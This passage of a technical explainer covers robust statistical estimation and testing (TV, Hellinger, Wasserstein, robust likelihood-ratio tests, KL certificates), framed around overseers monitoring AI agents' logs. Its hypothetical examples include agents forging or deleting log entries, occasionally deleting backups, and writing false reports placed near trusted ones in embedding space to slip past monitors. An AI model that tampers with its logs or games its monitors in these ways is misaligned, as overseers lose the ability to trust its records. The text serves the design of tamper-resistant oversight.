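Chen and colleagues select events differently, using a tournament between pairs of candidate models. For each pair, the event is the set of outcomes that the first model makes more probable than the second does. The model whose predicted probability for that event is closer to the observed share wins. For N(0,1) and N(1,1), the event is "below 0.5", and the models predict 69% and 31%. If the genuine records come from N(0,1) and 5% of all records are forged around 20, the observed share is about 66%, so N(0,1)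 wins. The developer then chooses the candidate with the most wins. The resulting TV error is of order ε plus the usual sampling error, which is the best possible rate, and the developer doesn't need to know ε. A thousand candidates require nearly half a million comparisons.

### Many numbers per record

The median loses its advantage when each record contains many numbers. Suppose each record contains 100 numbers, and the adversary forges 5% of the records with a 20 in every position. The median of each position moves by 0.066, so the vector of medians is 0.66 from the true centre. The TV bound remains 0.25, because the TV between two such normal distributions depends only on the distance between their centres.

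*Tukey's median* avoids the accumulation of errors. A point's depth is the smallest share of the data on either side of any hyperplane through it, and Tukey's median is the deepest point. Chen, Gao and Ren proved in 2017 that, for n records of p numbers, its squared error is of order p/n or ε², whichever is larger, and that no method has a better rate. Ignoring constants, if there are 10,000 records of 100 numbers, about 1,000 can be forged before the error grows beyond its usual size. The limit is only about 100 when the median of each position is taken separately.

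This is closely related to minimising a restricted TV. Kanamori, Yokoyama and Kawashima (2024), in *Robust Estimation for Kernel Exponential Families with Smoothed Total Variation Distances*, write Tukey's median as the minimiser of a distance based only on events of the form "the record lies on this side of a hyperplane". Searching all hyperplanes becomes very slow as the number of dimensions grows. Chen and colleagues describe their algorithm for a related method, which estimates covariance matrices, as usable up to about ten dimensions. Researchers therefore train a neural network, called a critic, to search for the event whose probability differs most between the model and the data, and adjust the model until the critic finds no clear difference. Kanamori and colleagues describe this as efficient in practice but without a proven limit on the computing time.

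### Why TV fits can be unstable

The second objection to TV is statistical. Donoho and Liu (1988), in *Pathologies of some Minimum Distance Estimators*, studied fits of N(θ,1) under several distances. The estimates for TV, Kolmogorov–Smirnov and a few others can have very large variances even when the data are arbitrarily close to the model in the chosen distance. They can even be inconsistent, meaning they don't converge to the right value as the sample grows. Hellinger distance does not seem to have this problem.

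The minimum TV estimator doesn't always have a unique answer. For example, the TV between N(0,1) and N(0.125,1) is 0.05, so the two densities have 95% of their probability in common. An adversary could take data from N(0,1), remove some of the lower records so that only the common part remains, and add records at 200 to make up the other 5%. The result is at a TV of exactly 0.05 from N(0,1), from N(0.125,1) and from every normal distribution with variance 1 and a mean in between, because none of those densities falls below the common part. Where the estimate lands between 0 and 0.125 then depends on sampling noise and software details, and collecting more data doesn't help. The Hellinger fit to the same data has one answer, 0.063.

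In this example the instability stays well inside the guaranteed error of 0.25, so it would be more a nuisance than a danger. It matters more to a developer who compares two fits, say from this month's log and last month's, and needs to know whether a difference of 0.1 is meaningful. The relevant property of Hellinger distance is that it is an ordinary straight-line distance between the square roots of the densities. The Cramér–von Mises distance is also a straight-line distance, but between cumulative curves. It averages the squared gaps between them, whereas Kolmogorov–Smirnov takes the largest gap. Donoho and Liu found no such instability with Cramér–von Mises either, and a developer can compute it directly from a sample.

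### Hellinger fits: nearly free on clean data

The main argument for Hellinger distance is that its estimates lose almost no precision when nobody has tampered with the data. In 1977, Rudolf Beran showed that minimum Hellinger estimates are both robust and *efficient*, meaning that in large samples their variance on clean data equals that of maximum likelihood. By comparison, the median of normal data has a variance 57% higher than the mean's in large samples, so a developer who uses the median as a precaution needs 57% more records for the same precision.

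Hellinger distance has the same problem with finite samples as TV, since H between a set of points and a continuous model is also 1. The usual solution is to smooth the sample into a density by replacing each record with a small bump. Basu and Lindsay (1994), in *Minimum Disparity Estimation for Continuous Models*, smooth the model the same way as the data, so that smoothing doesn't create a mismatch between the two. They tested this on 50 samples of 50 records from N(0,1). The standard deviation of the estimates was between 0.145 and 0.148, depending on the width of the bumps, against 0.144 for maximum likelihood.

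Basu and Lindsay then replaced five records in each sample with the value 3. The maximum likelihood estimate moved to 0.31 on average. The Hellinger estimate moved to 0.11 with the narrowest bumps and to 0.26 with the widest. These errors are far below the bound of 1.36 for 10% contamination. As Basu and Lindsay moved the five bad values outward from 3, the effect on the Hellinger estimate faded, and at 7 it had almost vanished. An adversary would therefore mislead a Hellinger fit more by forging moderately unusual records than extreme ones.

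Basu and Lindsay also compared the Hellinger estimate with Huber's estimator, which averages the records after capping their distance from the centre. When the two had equal bias under contamination, the Hellinger estimate was more precise on clean data, with a standard deviation of 0.147 against 0.162 in one pairing, but Huber's was slightly more precise on contaminated data. These simulations are small and use a single number per record, so they are weak evidence about models with many parameters.

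### How a Hellinger fit weighs surprising records

The *influence curve*, the standard tool for measuring robustness, is misleading for the Hellinger estimate. It shows how fast an estimate moves when someone adds a tiny share of records at a given point. For the maximum likelihood estimate of a normal distribution's mean, this rate grows without limit as the point moves outward. Basu and Lindsay show that the Hellinger estimate has exactly the same influence curve, yet in their simulations distant records had no effect on it.

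Lindsay (1994), in *Efficiency Versus Robustness*, resolved the conflict with what he called the *residual adjustment function*. Let d(x) be the observed share of records at outcome x and m(x) the share the model predicts. The residual r = (d − m)/m says how surprising the outcome is. It is zero when prediction and observation agree, −1 when no records appear at all, and very large when records pile up where the model expects almost none. The fitted parameter solves

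Σ A(r) · m · (slope of log m in θ) = 0,

and A is the residual adjustment function. For maximum likelihood, A(r) = r. For Hellinger distance, A(r) = 2(√(1 + r) − 1).

Suppose 5% of the records fall on a single outcome. If the model gives that outcome a probability of 1 in 10,000, A(r) · m is 0.050 for maximum likelihood and 0.0043 for Hellinger. If the model gives it 1 in 100 million, the value stays at 0.050 for maximum likelihood but falls to 0.00004 for Hellinger. The slope, which for a normal model is the distance from the centre, grows much too slowly to offset that fall.

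The influence curve does not show the effect because it describes only a share of forged records that is tiny even compared with m. In that case r is close to zero, where all these functions A have the same slope. A forger who puts 5% of the data on an outcome with a probability of 1 in 100 million produces an r of about five million, far outside that range. Lindsay also used the behaviour of A for very large r to establish a breakdown point of 50%.

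For missing records, r is −1, so A is −1 under maximum likelihood and −2 under Hellinger. The square root that reduces the weight of unexpected records therefore doubles the weight of missing ones relative to maximum likelihood. This is why the agent that deleted its slowest tasks moved the Hellinger estimate to −0.18 and the maximum likelihood estimate only to −0.11.

The curvature of A at zero determines the trade-off. Lindsay calls this the *estimation curvature*, and it is 0 for maximum likelihood and −½ for Hellinger. Basu and Lindsay tried a family of related distances with different curvatures and found that more negative values reduced the bias considerably while raising the standard deviation only a little.

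### Limiting what one record can contribute

Smoothing works poorly when each record contains many numbers, because the data are too sparse to estimate the density well. *A New Method for Estimation and Model Selection* (Baraud, Birgé and Sart, 2014) introduced *ρ-estimators* (rho-estimators), which keep the Hellinger guarantee without smoothing. In regular problems, they behave like maximum likelihood on large clean samples.

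The idea starts from another way of writing maximum likelihood. To judge a candidate density q, compare it with every rival q′ by adding up log(q′(x)/q(x)) over all records, and note the largest total any rival achieves. The best candidate is the one for which this largest total is smallest. The logarithm has no upper limit, so a single record can decide a comparison. A ρ-estimator replaces it with

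ψ(√(q′(x)/q(x))), where ψ(u) = (u − 1)/(u + 1),

which always lies between −1 and 1.

In a sample of 20 records, 19 are honest draws from q = N(0,1) and one is forged at 20. When q is compared with the rival q′ = N(1,1), the forged record adds 19.5 to the total log-likelihood ratio in favour of the rival. Each honest record subtracts 0.5 on average, so the 19 subtract about 9.5 and likelihood selects the rival by about 10. With ψ, the forged record adds almost 1 and each honest record subtracts about 0.12 on average, so the total is about −1.2 and N(0,1) is selected.

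*Rho-estimators revisited* bounds the estimation error for any data distribution. The squared Hellinger error is at most a constant times the squared Hellinger distance from the data's distribution to the nearest model, plus a term for sampling error. The records can have different distributions, so a few of them can be arbitrary. But they must be independent, so the bound doesn't cover an adversary who reads the honest log before choosing what to replace.

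With this ψ, the constant in the theorem is about 150. At 5% contamination the squared distance can be 0.025, and 150 times that is more than 1, the largest value H² can take. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing unless contamination is below about 1.3%. The method probably does much better in practice, as the example with 20 records suggests.

The same article includes a result by Weijie Su that partly restores the case for maximum likelihood. If the family of models is convex, meaning that any mixture of two members is also a member, then the maximum likelihood estimate is itself a ρ-estimator. Histograms with fixed bins are convex, and so is a model of a log that gives each kind of entry its own probability. For the log, the maximum likelihood estimate is the observed share of each kind of entry, so forging 5% of the entries changes no share by more than five percentage points. The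 normal distributions aren't convex, since an equal mixture of N(0,1) and N(4,1) has two peaks. In the running example, the distant records pull the fit toward them because a normal distribution can't represent a small separate group.

### Hellinger error when the data contain several groups

A developer who fits by TV may still care about the fit's Hellinger error, for instance because 1 − H² multiplies across independent records. In general, a TV of ε guarantees only that H is at most √ε. For single normal distributions with close means, the two distances are nearly proportional, so an error of order ε in one is also of order ε in the other. The √ε in the earlier bound came from measuring the forgery in Hellinger distance, and fitting by TV avoids it.

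*Sharp Inequalities between Total Variation and Hellinger Distances for Gaussian Mixtures* (Jung and Gao, 2026) extends this to mixtures of normal distributions, such as task times for several kinds of task. If the centres of the groups lie within a known range, H is at most TV raised to a power that approaches 1 as TV shrinks. This bound implies that, under Huber contamination, the best achievable Hellinger error is close to order ε, given enough data. The paper also constructs mixtures for which H and TV are not proportional, a slightly disappointing answer to an open question.

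However, the power approaches 1 extremely slowly. It differs from 1 by a constant divided by log log(1/TV), and the constant in the upper bound is slightly more than 2. That bound improves on the general √TV only when TV is below about 10⁻²⁴. Contamination in practice will be far heavier, so the theorem doesn't yet guarantee an overseer a smaller Hellinger error than the general inequality does.

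## Wasserstein distance and how to protect it from outliers

In the running example, forging 5% of the records with values around 20 gives a W1 of 1, and moving those records to 200 raises it to 10. Statisticians still use W1 because it accounts for how close outcomes are to each other. If every actual rating is 7, only W1 is lower for a model that always predicts 7.1 than for one that always predicts 9. It also shrinks steadily as the model improves, which developers need when they train a model through many small adjustments. Image generators are the main case, since a generated image almost never matches a real one pixel for pixel.

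W1 also works with finite samples. Unlike TV, the W1 between a sample and its continuous source falls to zero as the sample grows, though it can fall very slowly. *Robust Estimation under the Wasserstein Distance* (Nietert, Cummings and Goldfeld, 2024) gives a rate of n^(−1/d) for n records of d numbers each, when d is more than 2. At that rate, with 100 numbers per record, halving the distance takes 2¹⁰⁰ times as many records.

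### Why one distant record can dominate

The second definition of W1, its *dual form*, explains the sensitivity to outliers:

W1(P, Q) = max over f of (average of f under P − average of f under Q),

where f can be any function with |f(x) − f(y)| ≤ d(x, y). For single numbers, this means that the slope of f never exceeds 1. In the running example f(x) = x attains the maximum, so the gap grows in proportion to how far out the forged records lie. The slope of f has a limit, but its height doesn't.

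TV has the same formula, but it limits the range of f instead of its slope. The function f must stay between 0 and 1 but can jump abruptly from one to the other. Forging a share ε of the data can therefore change the gap by at most ε, while a tiny shift in tightly clustered data can change it by 1.

### When every record shifts a little

When W1 limits the corruption, so that the adversary may move records by at most ε on average, the mean shifts by at most ε. The second moment, the average of x², has no such bound, because the slope of x² grows without limit as x moves away from zero. For example, with ε = 0.1, an adversary could move one record in a thousand by 100. On N(0,1) data, this would shift the mean by 0.1 but raise the second moment from 1 to 11.

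Zhu and colleagues exclude such cases with a version of resilience that uses *friendly perturbations* instead of deleting records. For a given function f, such as f(x) = x², a friendly perturbation moves the records by at most ε on average, and it moves each value of f only toward the average of f after the move. The data are resilient if no friendly perturbation changes the average of f by much. With ε = 0.1, friendly perturbations can change the second moment of N(0,1) by at most about 0.34. In the corrupted data above, pulling the distant records back in also moves the records by 0.1 on average, but it lowers the second moment by 10.

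The proof needs a midpoint that two nearby distributions can both reach by friendly perturbations. W1 pairs each record of one distribution with a record of the other. If f takes the values a and b on a pair, the proof moves both values to the median of a, b and μ, where μ is the average of all the values after the move. Some μ always satisfies this definition. With a = 2, b = 5 and μ = 3, both values move to 3. The values in both distributions move only toward μ, so if the distributions are resilient, their original averages of f are close to μ and therefore to each other.

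If the third moment of the data is at most σ³, the worst-case error in the second moment is of order σ^1.5 · √ε. If the fourth moment is at most σ⁴, the error is of order σ^(4/3) · ε^(2/3). The error never exceeds order σ², however large the budget, so Zhu and colleagues describe the breakdown point as infinite in general. This is a weak guarantee, because the moment assumption alone already limits the second moment to σ².

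Linear regression needs a limit on the coefficients as well. If the true coefficient is 1,000, shifting an input by 0.1 changes the prediction by 100. Zhu and colleagues show that without a limit the worst-case error is infinite, even for normally distributed inputs and noiseless outcomes. With a limit and bounded third moments, the squared error exceeds the noise level by at most order √ε when ε is small.

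Chao and Dobriban proved that no method has a smaller worst-case error than the sample mean under W2 shifts, and they calculated that error exactly. For 100 records with variance 1 and a permitted shift of 0.1, the worst-case squared error is 0.01 without an adversary, 0.02 if the adversary adds the same amount to every record, and 0.04 if the adversary sees the whole sample and coordinates the changes. The worst coordinated attack increases whatever error the sample mean already had. Ordinary least squares likewise has the smallest worst-case prediction error in linear regression. An overseer concerned only about small shifts in every record therefore can't reduce worst-case error in these two problems by using a robust method.

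### Discarding some of the mass first

The overseer usually can't rule out a few extreme records, so W1 must be modified to handle them. Nietert, Cummings and Goldfeld compute the *outlier-robust Wasserstein distance*, W1^ε, by discarding up to a share ε of the mass from each distribution, chosen to minimize W1 between what remains. Mathematicians had already studied this problem under the name *partial optimal transport*. Replacing up to a share ε of just one distribution and then computing the ordinary W1 gives the same number.

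Suppose an agent's task times followed N(0,1) in a trusted month and follow N(1,1) now, so the true W1 is 1. The table shows what an overseer would compute with ε = 5%.

| Current log | W1 | W1^ε |
|---|---|---|
| No forged records | 1 | 0.75 |
| 5% forged around 20 | 1.95 | 0.85 |
| 5% forged around 200 | 10.95 | 0.85 |

Even without forged records, W1^ε underestimates the change, because it discards some of the slowest current tasks and some of the fastest earlier ones. An adversary who replaces 5% of the current records to hide the slowdown can lower W1^ε to about 0.56. Replacing 5% of the records can't raise it above 1, but can raise ordinary W1 without limit.

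W1^ε is zero whenever the TV between the two distributions is at most ε, so strictly speaking it isn't a distance. It also discards sufficiently rare disasters, whether they are real or forged. For the agent that deletes a customer's backups in one task out of a thousand, placing a deletion 10,000 units from an ordinary outcome raised W1 to 10. With ε at 0.1% or more, W1^ε is zero however far away the deletion is placed.

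If an adversary can corrupt a third of each log, W1^ε with ε = 1/3 can be zero however different the original logs were. The adversary replaces a third of each log with records drawn from the other, so one log becomes two parts P to one part Q and the other becomes the reverse. W1^ε can then discard a third of each log, removing the excess P from the first and the excess Q from the second, which leaves two identical logs. Nietert and colleagues prove that the error stays bounded when the corrupted fraction is below one third, given resilient data and enough records.

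### A penalty on the height of the test function

Discarding mass corresponds to a small change in the dual form:

W1^ε(P, Q) = max over f of (average of f under P − average of f under Q − ε · range of f),

where f again has a slope of at most 1, and its range is its highest value minus its lowest. In the table's example, let f(x) = x up to some cap between 5 and 15, and let f stay flat above it. Raising the cap by 1 increases the average of f over the current log by 0.05, because the forged 5% lie above the cap. It also increases the penalty by 0.05. The forged records therefore contribute nothing extra, whether they are at 20 or at 200.

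The best f also shows what the calculation discarded, because the mass removed from P lies where f is highest and the mass removed from Q lies where f is lowest. It would be sensible for an overseer to have people read the discarded records, because some may record real disasters.

### How large the remaining error is

A developer can use W1^ε as the distance in minimum distance estimation. Suppose the q-th moment of the honest data's distance from some centre is at most σ^q, and measure the error of the fitted distribution in W_p, which averages p-th powers of distances. Nietert and colleagues prove that the best achievable worst-case error with unlimited data is of order

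σ · ε^(1/p − 1/q),

and that this estimator achieves it. For W1 and data with a bounded second moment, the order is σ√ε, or 0.22σ at 5% contamination. A bounded fourth moment lowers this to 0.11σ. These figures leave out constant factors. For W2 with only a bounded second moment, the exponent is zero, so reducing the contamination doesn't improve the guarantee at all.

Two distributions show why the rate can't be better. In one, every record is 0. In the other, 95% of the records are 0 and 5% are 4.47, which makes the second moment 1. The adversary can turn either into the other by changing 5% of the records. W1 between them is 0.05 × 4.47 = 0.22, so any estimate is wrong by at least 0.11 in one of the two cases.

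The W1 error is larger when each record contains many numbers. If the d numbers in a record are uncorrelated and each has a variance of at most σ², the error is of order σ√(dε), or about 2.2σ for 100 numbers and 5% contamination. The error in estimating the mean alone has no factor of √d. With a finite sample, the developer must also add the W1 distance between a clean sample and the distribution it was drawn from, which shrinks slowly with sample size when d is large.

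Minimum TV estimation has the same guarantee with unlimited data. Nietert and colleagues acknowledge that it also does nearly as well on finite samples if the developer allows a somewhat larger family of models. The stronger argument for W1^ε is that developers already have software that trains models by W1 and can easily add the penalty.

The overseer also has to choose ε. *Outlier-Robust Optimal Transport* (Nietert, Cummings and Goldfeld, 2023), an earlier version of the work, suggests computing the robust distance for a range of discarded shares. The distance falls steeply as outliers are removed, and the curve bends at the true contamination level. The proof assumes that the outliers lie farther from the honest data than any two honest records lie from each other. An adversary who knows the method can violate this assumption by placing the forged records closer to the honest data.

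### Experiments with image generators

A *Wasserstein generative adversarial network*, or WGAN, trains two neural networks against each other. A generator turns random numbers into images, and a critic approximates the best f in the dual form by scoring real images high and generated ones low. The robust version changes one line of code. The ordinary critic maximises its average score on the data minus its average score on generated images. The robust critic maximises

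average score on data − (1 − ε) · average score on generated images − ε · highest score on data.

This version discards mass only from the data, since nobody has tampered with the generator's output.

Nietert and colleagues trained WGANs on a mixture of 80% handwritten digits and 20% random noise, with ε set to 0.25. They also trained a more advanced generator, StyleGAN 2, on 80% photographs of faces and 20% handwritten digits. In sample images from both experiments, the ordinary version reproduced the contamination and the robust version mostly left it out.

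In a third experiment, from their 2024 paper, Nietert and colleagues used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, with 5% random noise and ε set to 0.07. They scored the generators by Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares generated and clean images using features computed by an image-recognition network. Lower scores are better. After 100,000 training batches, the robust WGAN scored 18.9 and the ordinary one 31.4. Two earlier robust methods scored 30.4 and 40.8, although the second used a different network architecture, which probably explains part of its poor result.

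These results are encouraging, but they are weak evidence of how the method would handle a deliberate attack. The contamination was noise or unrelated images, not designed to fool the critic, and the experimenters knew roughly how much of it there was. The theory also doesn't fully explain the success. A generator flexible enough to reproduce the contaminated data exactly would also bring the robust distance to zero, so minimising that distance doesn't by itself favour the clean images. Nietert and colleagues suspect that the training procedure favours them, but leave the explanation to future work.

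### Replaced records and shifted records together

Oversight data may contain both kinds of corruption. A chatbot's confident tone might add a tenth of a point to every rating, while somebody forges 1% of the ratings. Nietert, Goldfeld and Shafiee (2023), in *Outlier-Robust Wasserstein DRO*, model this by shifting the data by at most ρ in Wasserstein distance and then replacing a share ε of the records. The observed data are then within ρ of the honest data in the outlier-robust distance.

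In *distributionally robust optimisation* (DRO), the developer considers every distribution that could plausibly be the honest one, rather than relying on a single fitted distribution, and picks the decision with the smallest worst-case average loss across them. Ordinary Wasserstein DRO considers every distribution within a given Wasserstein distance of the data. A few outliers can distort that set badly, and in some simple regression problems they make the excess loss infinite. The robust version replaces the Wasserstein distance with W1^ε and keeps only distributions that also satisfy a moment assumption.

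For data whose covariance is at most that of N(0,1) in every direction, the decision's excess loss is at most of order

L · (ρ + √(dε)),

where L is the greatest rate at which the best decision's loss changes as a record moves. For one number per record, shifting everything by 0.1 and replacing 1% of the records contribute equally, 0.1 each. For 100 numbers per record, the replaced records contribute 1 and the shift still contributes 0.1. Replacement is therefore the larger worry in high dimensions, unless the loss depends on only a few combinations of the numbers, in which case their count takes the place of d. Nietert and colleagues also show that, for W1, no method can improve on this kind of bound by more than a constant factor when it has to work for a whole class of such losses.

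### The distance between two texts

Most oversight data for language models are text, and using W1 on text requires choosing how to measure the distance between two texts. The following is analysis rather than an experimental result. Counting changed words is a poor choice, because "the agent deleted the backup" and "the agent never deleted the backup" differ by only one word. The natural alternative is a learned *embedding*, a neural network that turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. FID uses a network in much the same way for images.

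W1 is then only as trustworthy as the embedding. Suppose unrelated reports lie about 1 apart, but the embedding places the two sentences about the backup only 0.02 apart. An agent that swaps the true sentence for the false one in 5% of its reports changes W1 by at most 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001, which sampling noise would easily hide. TV between the two sets of reports could be as high as 0.05, because TV treats any two different texts as completely different. (For the same reason, TV is nearly useless on raw text, where even two honest reports rarely match word for word.)

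Such an attack can arise without anyone planning it. If a developer trains a policy to keep its reports close to trusted ones in W1, training rewards any text that the embedding places near a trusted report, even if the text is false. Discarding the mass that has to move farthest doesn't help, because these false reports are close to the trusted ones.

An overseer could avoid embeddings by sorting reports into a few categories and setting the distances by hand, as with the 10,000 units for a deleted backup. The distances would then be harder to exploit, but a misleading report could still fool the person or system that categorizes it.

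## What an evaluator can establish from a finite sample

An evaluator often needs less than a fitted model, such as a verdict on whether an agent is harmless or a guarantee that its current log differs from a trusted one by at least some amount. Both have to come from a limited number of records, and that limit affects the divergence measures very differently.

### How many records a test needs

Let P be the distribution of log entries from a harmless agent and Q the distribution from a harmful one. The evaluator knows both distributions, sees n independent entries from one of the agents, and has to say which agent it is. Add the probability of accusing the harmless agent to the probability of clearing the harmful one. For the best possible test, the sum is

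1 − TV(Pⁿ, Qⁿ),

where Pⁿ and Qⁿ are the distributions of the whole n-entry log.

Because 1 − H² multiplies across independent entries, H² for a single entry is enough to bound this TV:

1 − (1 − H²)ⁿ ≤ TV(Pⁿ, Qⁿ) ≤ √(1 − (1 − H²)²ⁿ).

The squared Hellinger distance H² between the coding agent that passes half its tasks and the log that shows 90% passes is 0.106. An auditor needs between 8 and 21 entries to bring the sum of the two error probabilities down to 0.1. *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog, 2026) gives the general rule that the number needed is 1/H² up to a constant factor. Here 1/H² is 9.5.

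The TV of a single entry is a less precise guide than H² to how many entries an auditor needs, because it only places that number between about 1/TV and 1/TV². For example, the agent that occasionally deletes backups is at a TV of 0.001 from a harmless agent, and the same TV separates an agent that passes 50.1% of its tasks from one that passes 50%. An auditor needs about 2,300 entries to detect the deletions but about 2.7 million to detect the change in pass rate. H² differs accordingly, at 0.0005 in the first case and 0.0000005 in the second.

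The 1/H² rule treats the two errors alike. *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing* (Pensia, Jog and Loh, 2024) derives a formula for evaluators who want one error to be much rarer than the other, for instance because a false accusation would shut down a useful system. One version of the formula uses relatives of the Hellinger distance that replace the square root with other powers. These also multiply across independent records, and *The Sample Complexity of Distributed Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing under Information Constraints* (2025) uses this fact when each record reaches the evaluator only in compressed or privatised form.

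### Tests that tolerate false records

The best test multiplies the ratios q/p of all the entries and classifies the agent as harmful if the product is large enough. If harmless agents never delete backups, q/p is infinite for a deletion, so a single forged deletion makes the test misclassify a harmless agent. Huber's 1965 solution was to clip the ratio, replacing any value above an upper limit with the upper limit and any value below a lower limit with the lower limit.

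The limits depend on what the adversary can do. If it can move P or Q by up to ε in total variation, the evaluator has to consider every distribution within ε of P and every distribution within ε of Q. Huber found a *least favourable pair*, P* and Q*, which is the hardest pair to tell apart when one distribution is taken from each set. The clipped test is the ordinary likelihood ratio test between P* and Q*.

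With ε = 5%, the least favourable pair for the coding agent has pass rates of 55% and 85%. Each logged pass multiplies the evidence for the false log by 1.55 instead of 1.8, and each failure divides it by 3 instead of 5. The value of 1/H² rises from 9.5 to 17.7, so the auditor needs roughly twice as many records to protect against 5% contamination.

The evaluator can need many more entries than this. In an example from Vallinayagam and colleagues, with their parameter set to 0.001, a harmless agent's entries are split evenly between two routine kinds. A harmful agent's entries are 49% the first kind, 50.8% the second, and 0.2% a third kind that harmless agents never produce, such as deleted backups. The table shows 1/H² for the least favourable pair.

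| What the adversary can do | 1/H², approximately |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 960 |
| Remove 0.1% of records | 1,900 |
| Change 0.05% of records | 5,900 |
| Mix in 0.1% forged records | 8,200 |
| Change 0.1% of records | 31,000 |

Nearly all the evidence comes from deletions. An adversary who can change 0.1% of the records can hide half of a harmful agent's deletions, or forge as many in a harmless agent's log. Either way, deletions make up 0.1% of the log, so the evaluator has to rely on the small difference in routine entries. Vallinayagam and colleagues prove that the jump in the number of records needed becomes steeper as the contamination gets smaller, and conclude that there is probably no simple formula for that number in terms of P, Q and ε.

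The kind of adversary matters less than the table suggests. Up to a constant factor in the number of records, changing a share ε of them does no more damage than mixing in a share 2ε of corrupted ones. An adaptive adversary, who reads the whole honest log before tampering with it, also gains no more, up to a constant factor, than one who can't read the log but controls a slightly larger share. This is reassuring for an overseer whose AI system can read its own log.

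But underestimating ε can make the test accuse a harmless agent. Suppose the evaluator in this example sets the clipping limits for 0.03% changed records, and the adversary instead turns 0.1% of a harmless agent's entries into deletions. The average entry then counts slightly toward guilt, so the test becomes almost certain to accuse the agent as the log grows. Vallinayagam and colleagues show that when ε is very small, even a tiny relative underestimate can cause this failure.

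Describing the adversary's power in TV also affects which guarantees the evaluator can get from a finite sample. According to *From Asymptotic to Finite-Sample Minimax Robust Hypothesis Testing* (Gül, 2026), tests that are optimal against the worst case at every sample size exist for Huber contamination and for TV. If the evaluator instead allows every distribution within a given KL of P or Q, only tests that are optimal in the limit of many records are guaranteed to exist. Gül also derives the TV test for unequal contamination levels, which is useful because a harmful agent has more reason than a harmless one to edit its log.

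### Monitoring without a fixed end

An evaluator who monitors an agent continuously doesn't choose the sample size n in advance. *Huber-robust likelihood ratio tests for composite nulls and alternatives* (Saha and Ramdas, 2024) turns the clipped ratio into a running bet. The evaluator starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it after each record by a factor chosen so that the stake can't grow on average as long as the records come from within ε of the trusted distribution. The probability that the stake ever reaches 100 is then at most 1%, however long the monitoring lasts and even if the adversary adapts to earlier records.

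This test still needs a description of the harmful agent. *Beyond least-favorable distribution pairs* (Saha and Ramdas, 2026) removes that requirement for logs with a fixed list of entry types, by estimating the current distribution from past entries and basing each bet on that estimate. For example, suppose the trusted pass rate is 50%, ε is 5% and the current pass rate is 90%. The ideal bet multiplies the stake by 0.9/0.55 = 1.64 after a pass and by 0.1/0.45 = 0.22 after a failure. The logarithm of the stake then grows by 0.29 per entry on average, so the stake takes about 16 entries to grow 100-fold. Allowing for the paper's bound on the growth lost while learning the current pass rate raises this to roughly 28.

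The growth rate of 0.29 is the KL divergence from the current distribution to the nearest one the evaluator still trusts. KL is harmless here because clipping limits how much any one record can contribute.

### Certifying a difference

With enough data, a test will detect some difference between almost any two logs. Michel and Näf (2020), in *High Probability Lower Bounds for the Total Variation Distance*, therefore propose reporting a *certificate*, a lower bound on the total variation distance that holds with a stated confidence whatever the true distributions are. Zero is always a valid certificate, so a certificate's usefulness depends on how large it is.

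For TV, the evaluator can get one from any critic chosen before looking at the data. The critic labels each record as coming from P or from Q, and

TV(P, Q) ≥ share of P records labelled correctly + share of Q records labelled correctly − 1.

Even a bad critic gives a valid lower bound on total variation distance (TV), because TV is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to any event, and "the critic labels this record as trusted" is one such event. If the critic correctly labels 80% of 1,000 independent trusted records and 75% of 1,000 independent current ones, the estimated bound is 0.80 + 0.75 − 1 = 0.55. Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 0.055 at 95% confidence, which lowers the bound to 0.495. The margin shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of records of each kind. If an adversary may have changed 5% of the current records,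 the evaluator subtracts another 0.05.

Rare behaviour requires a careful choice of critic. Michel and Näf simulated two logs of 10,000 records each, with 1% of the records in one log drawn from a shifted distribution. A critic that flagged records with an estimated probability of contamination above 0.5 did no better than chance. With a cut-off of 0.7, it flagged 75 records in the contaminated log and 13 in the clean one. The difference in flagging rates gives a TV estimate of 0.0062, compared with a true value just under 0.01. An evaluator who picks the cut-off after seeing these results needs a larger margin of error, and Michel and Näf provide a version of the estimate that allows for this.

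### Why no certificate for KL exceeds ln N

*Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2020) proves a limit on the lower bound for KL(P ‖ Q) that an evaluator can certify from N records from Q, even if the evaluator knows P exactly. If a procedure gives a valid lower bound with confidence 1 − δ for all distributions, then with probability at least 1 − 4δ that bound is at most ln N.

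The proof compares Q with a slightly altered distribution,

Q̃ = (1 − 1/N)Q + (1/N)P.

The density of Q̃ is at least p/N everywhere, so the ratio p/q̃ never exceeds N and KL(P ‖ Q̃) is at most ln N, even if KL(P ‖ Q) is infinite. If an evaluator draws N records from Q̃, the probability that none of them comes from the added part is (1 − 1/N)ᴺ, which is at least 25% and approaches 37% as N grows. When that happens, the records are distributed exactly as if they came from Q.

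Suppose the procedure returned a value above ln N with probability greater than 4δ on records from Q. It would then do so with probability greater than ¼ · 4δ = δ on records from Q̃. Any value above ln N is false for Q̃, so this contradicts the requirement that the procedure be wrong with probability at most δ. The factor of ¼ is enough for the proof because the added part only has to be absent from the sample a quarter of the time, even though it appears more often than not.

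With 1,000 records, an evaluator can certify a KL divergence of at most 6.9 nats (the unit of KL with natural logarithms). Certifying 20 nats would take at least e²⁰ records, about 485 million.

Q̃ is Huber contamination of Q with ε = 1/N, where the "forged" records come from P. The limit applies even if nobody forges anything, because the evaluator can't rule out that the current agent behaves like the trusted one in one task out of N. This possibility hardly changes the other measures. The table shows what happens to each measure when P and Q share no outcomes and Q is mixed with 1% P. The last column applies the same proof to each measure.

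| Measure | P and Q disjoint | After mixing 1% of P into Q | Limit on certificates, N = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL(P ‖ Q) | ∞ | 4.6 | 6.9 |
| H² | 1 | 0.9 | 0.968 |
| TV | 1 | 0.99 | 0.999 |

In general the mixed values are at most ln(1/ε) for KL, 1 − √ε for H² and 1 − ε for TV.

The limit matters in practice because several popular methods train a neural network as a critic f to estimate KL from below. One of them, MINE, uses the bound

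KL(P ‖ Q) ≥ average of f under P − ln(average of e^f under Q).

If f is 50 on every record from P and 0 on every record from Q, the formula gives 50 nats. But if f is also 50 on an unseen 1/N share of Q, the true value of the bound is only about ln N. McAllester and Stratos also found an error in the published proof that MINE needs only a moderate number of samples. They suggest estimating information as a difference of two entropies instead, which can give realistic large values but has no guarantee. Certificates that assume something about the distributions might also escape the limit, though an overseer who suspects tampering has less reason to trust such assumptions.

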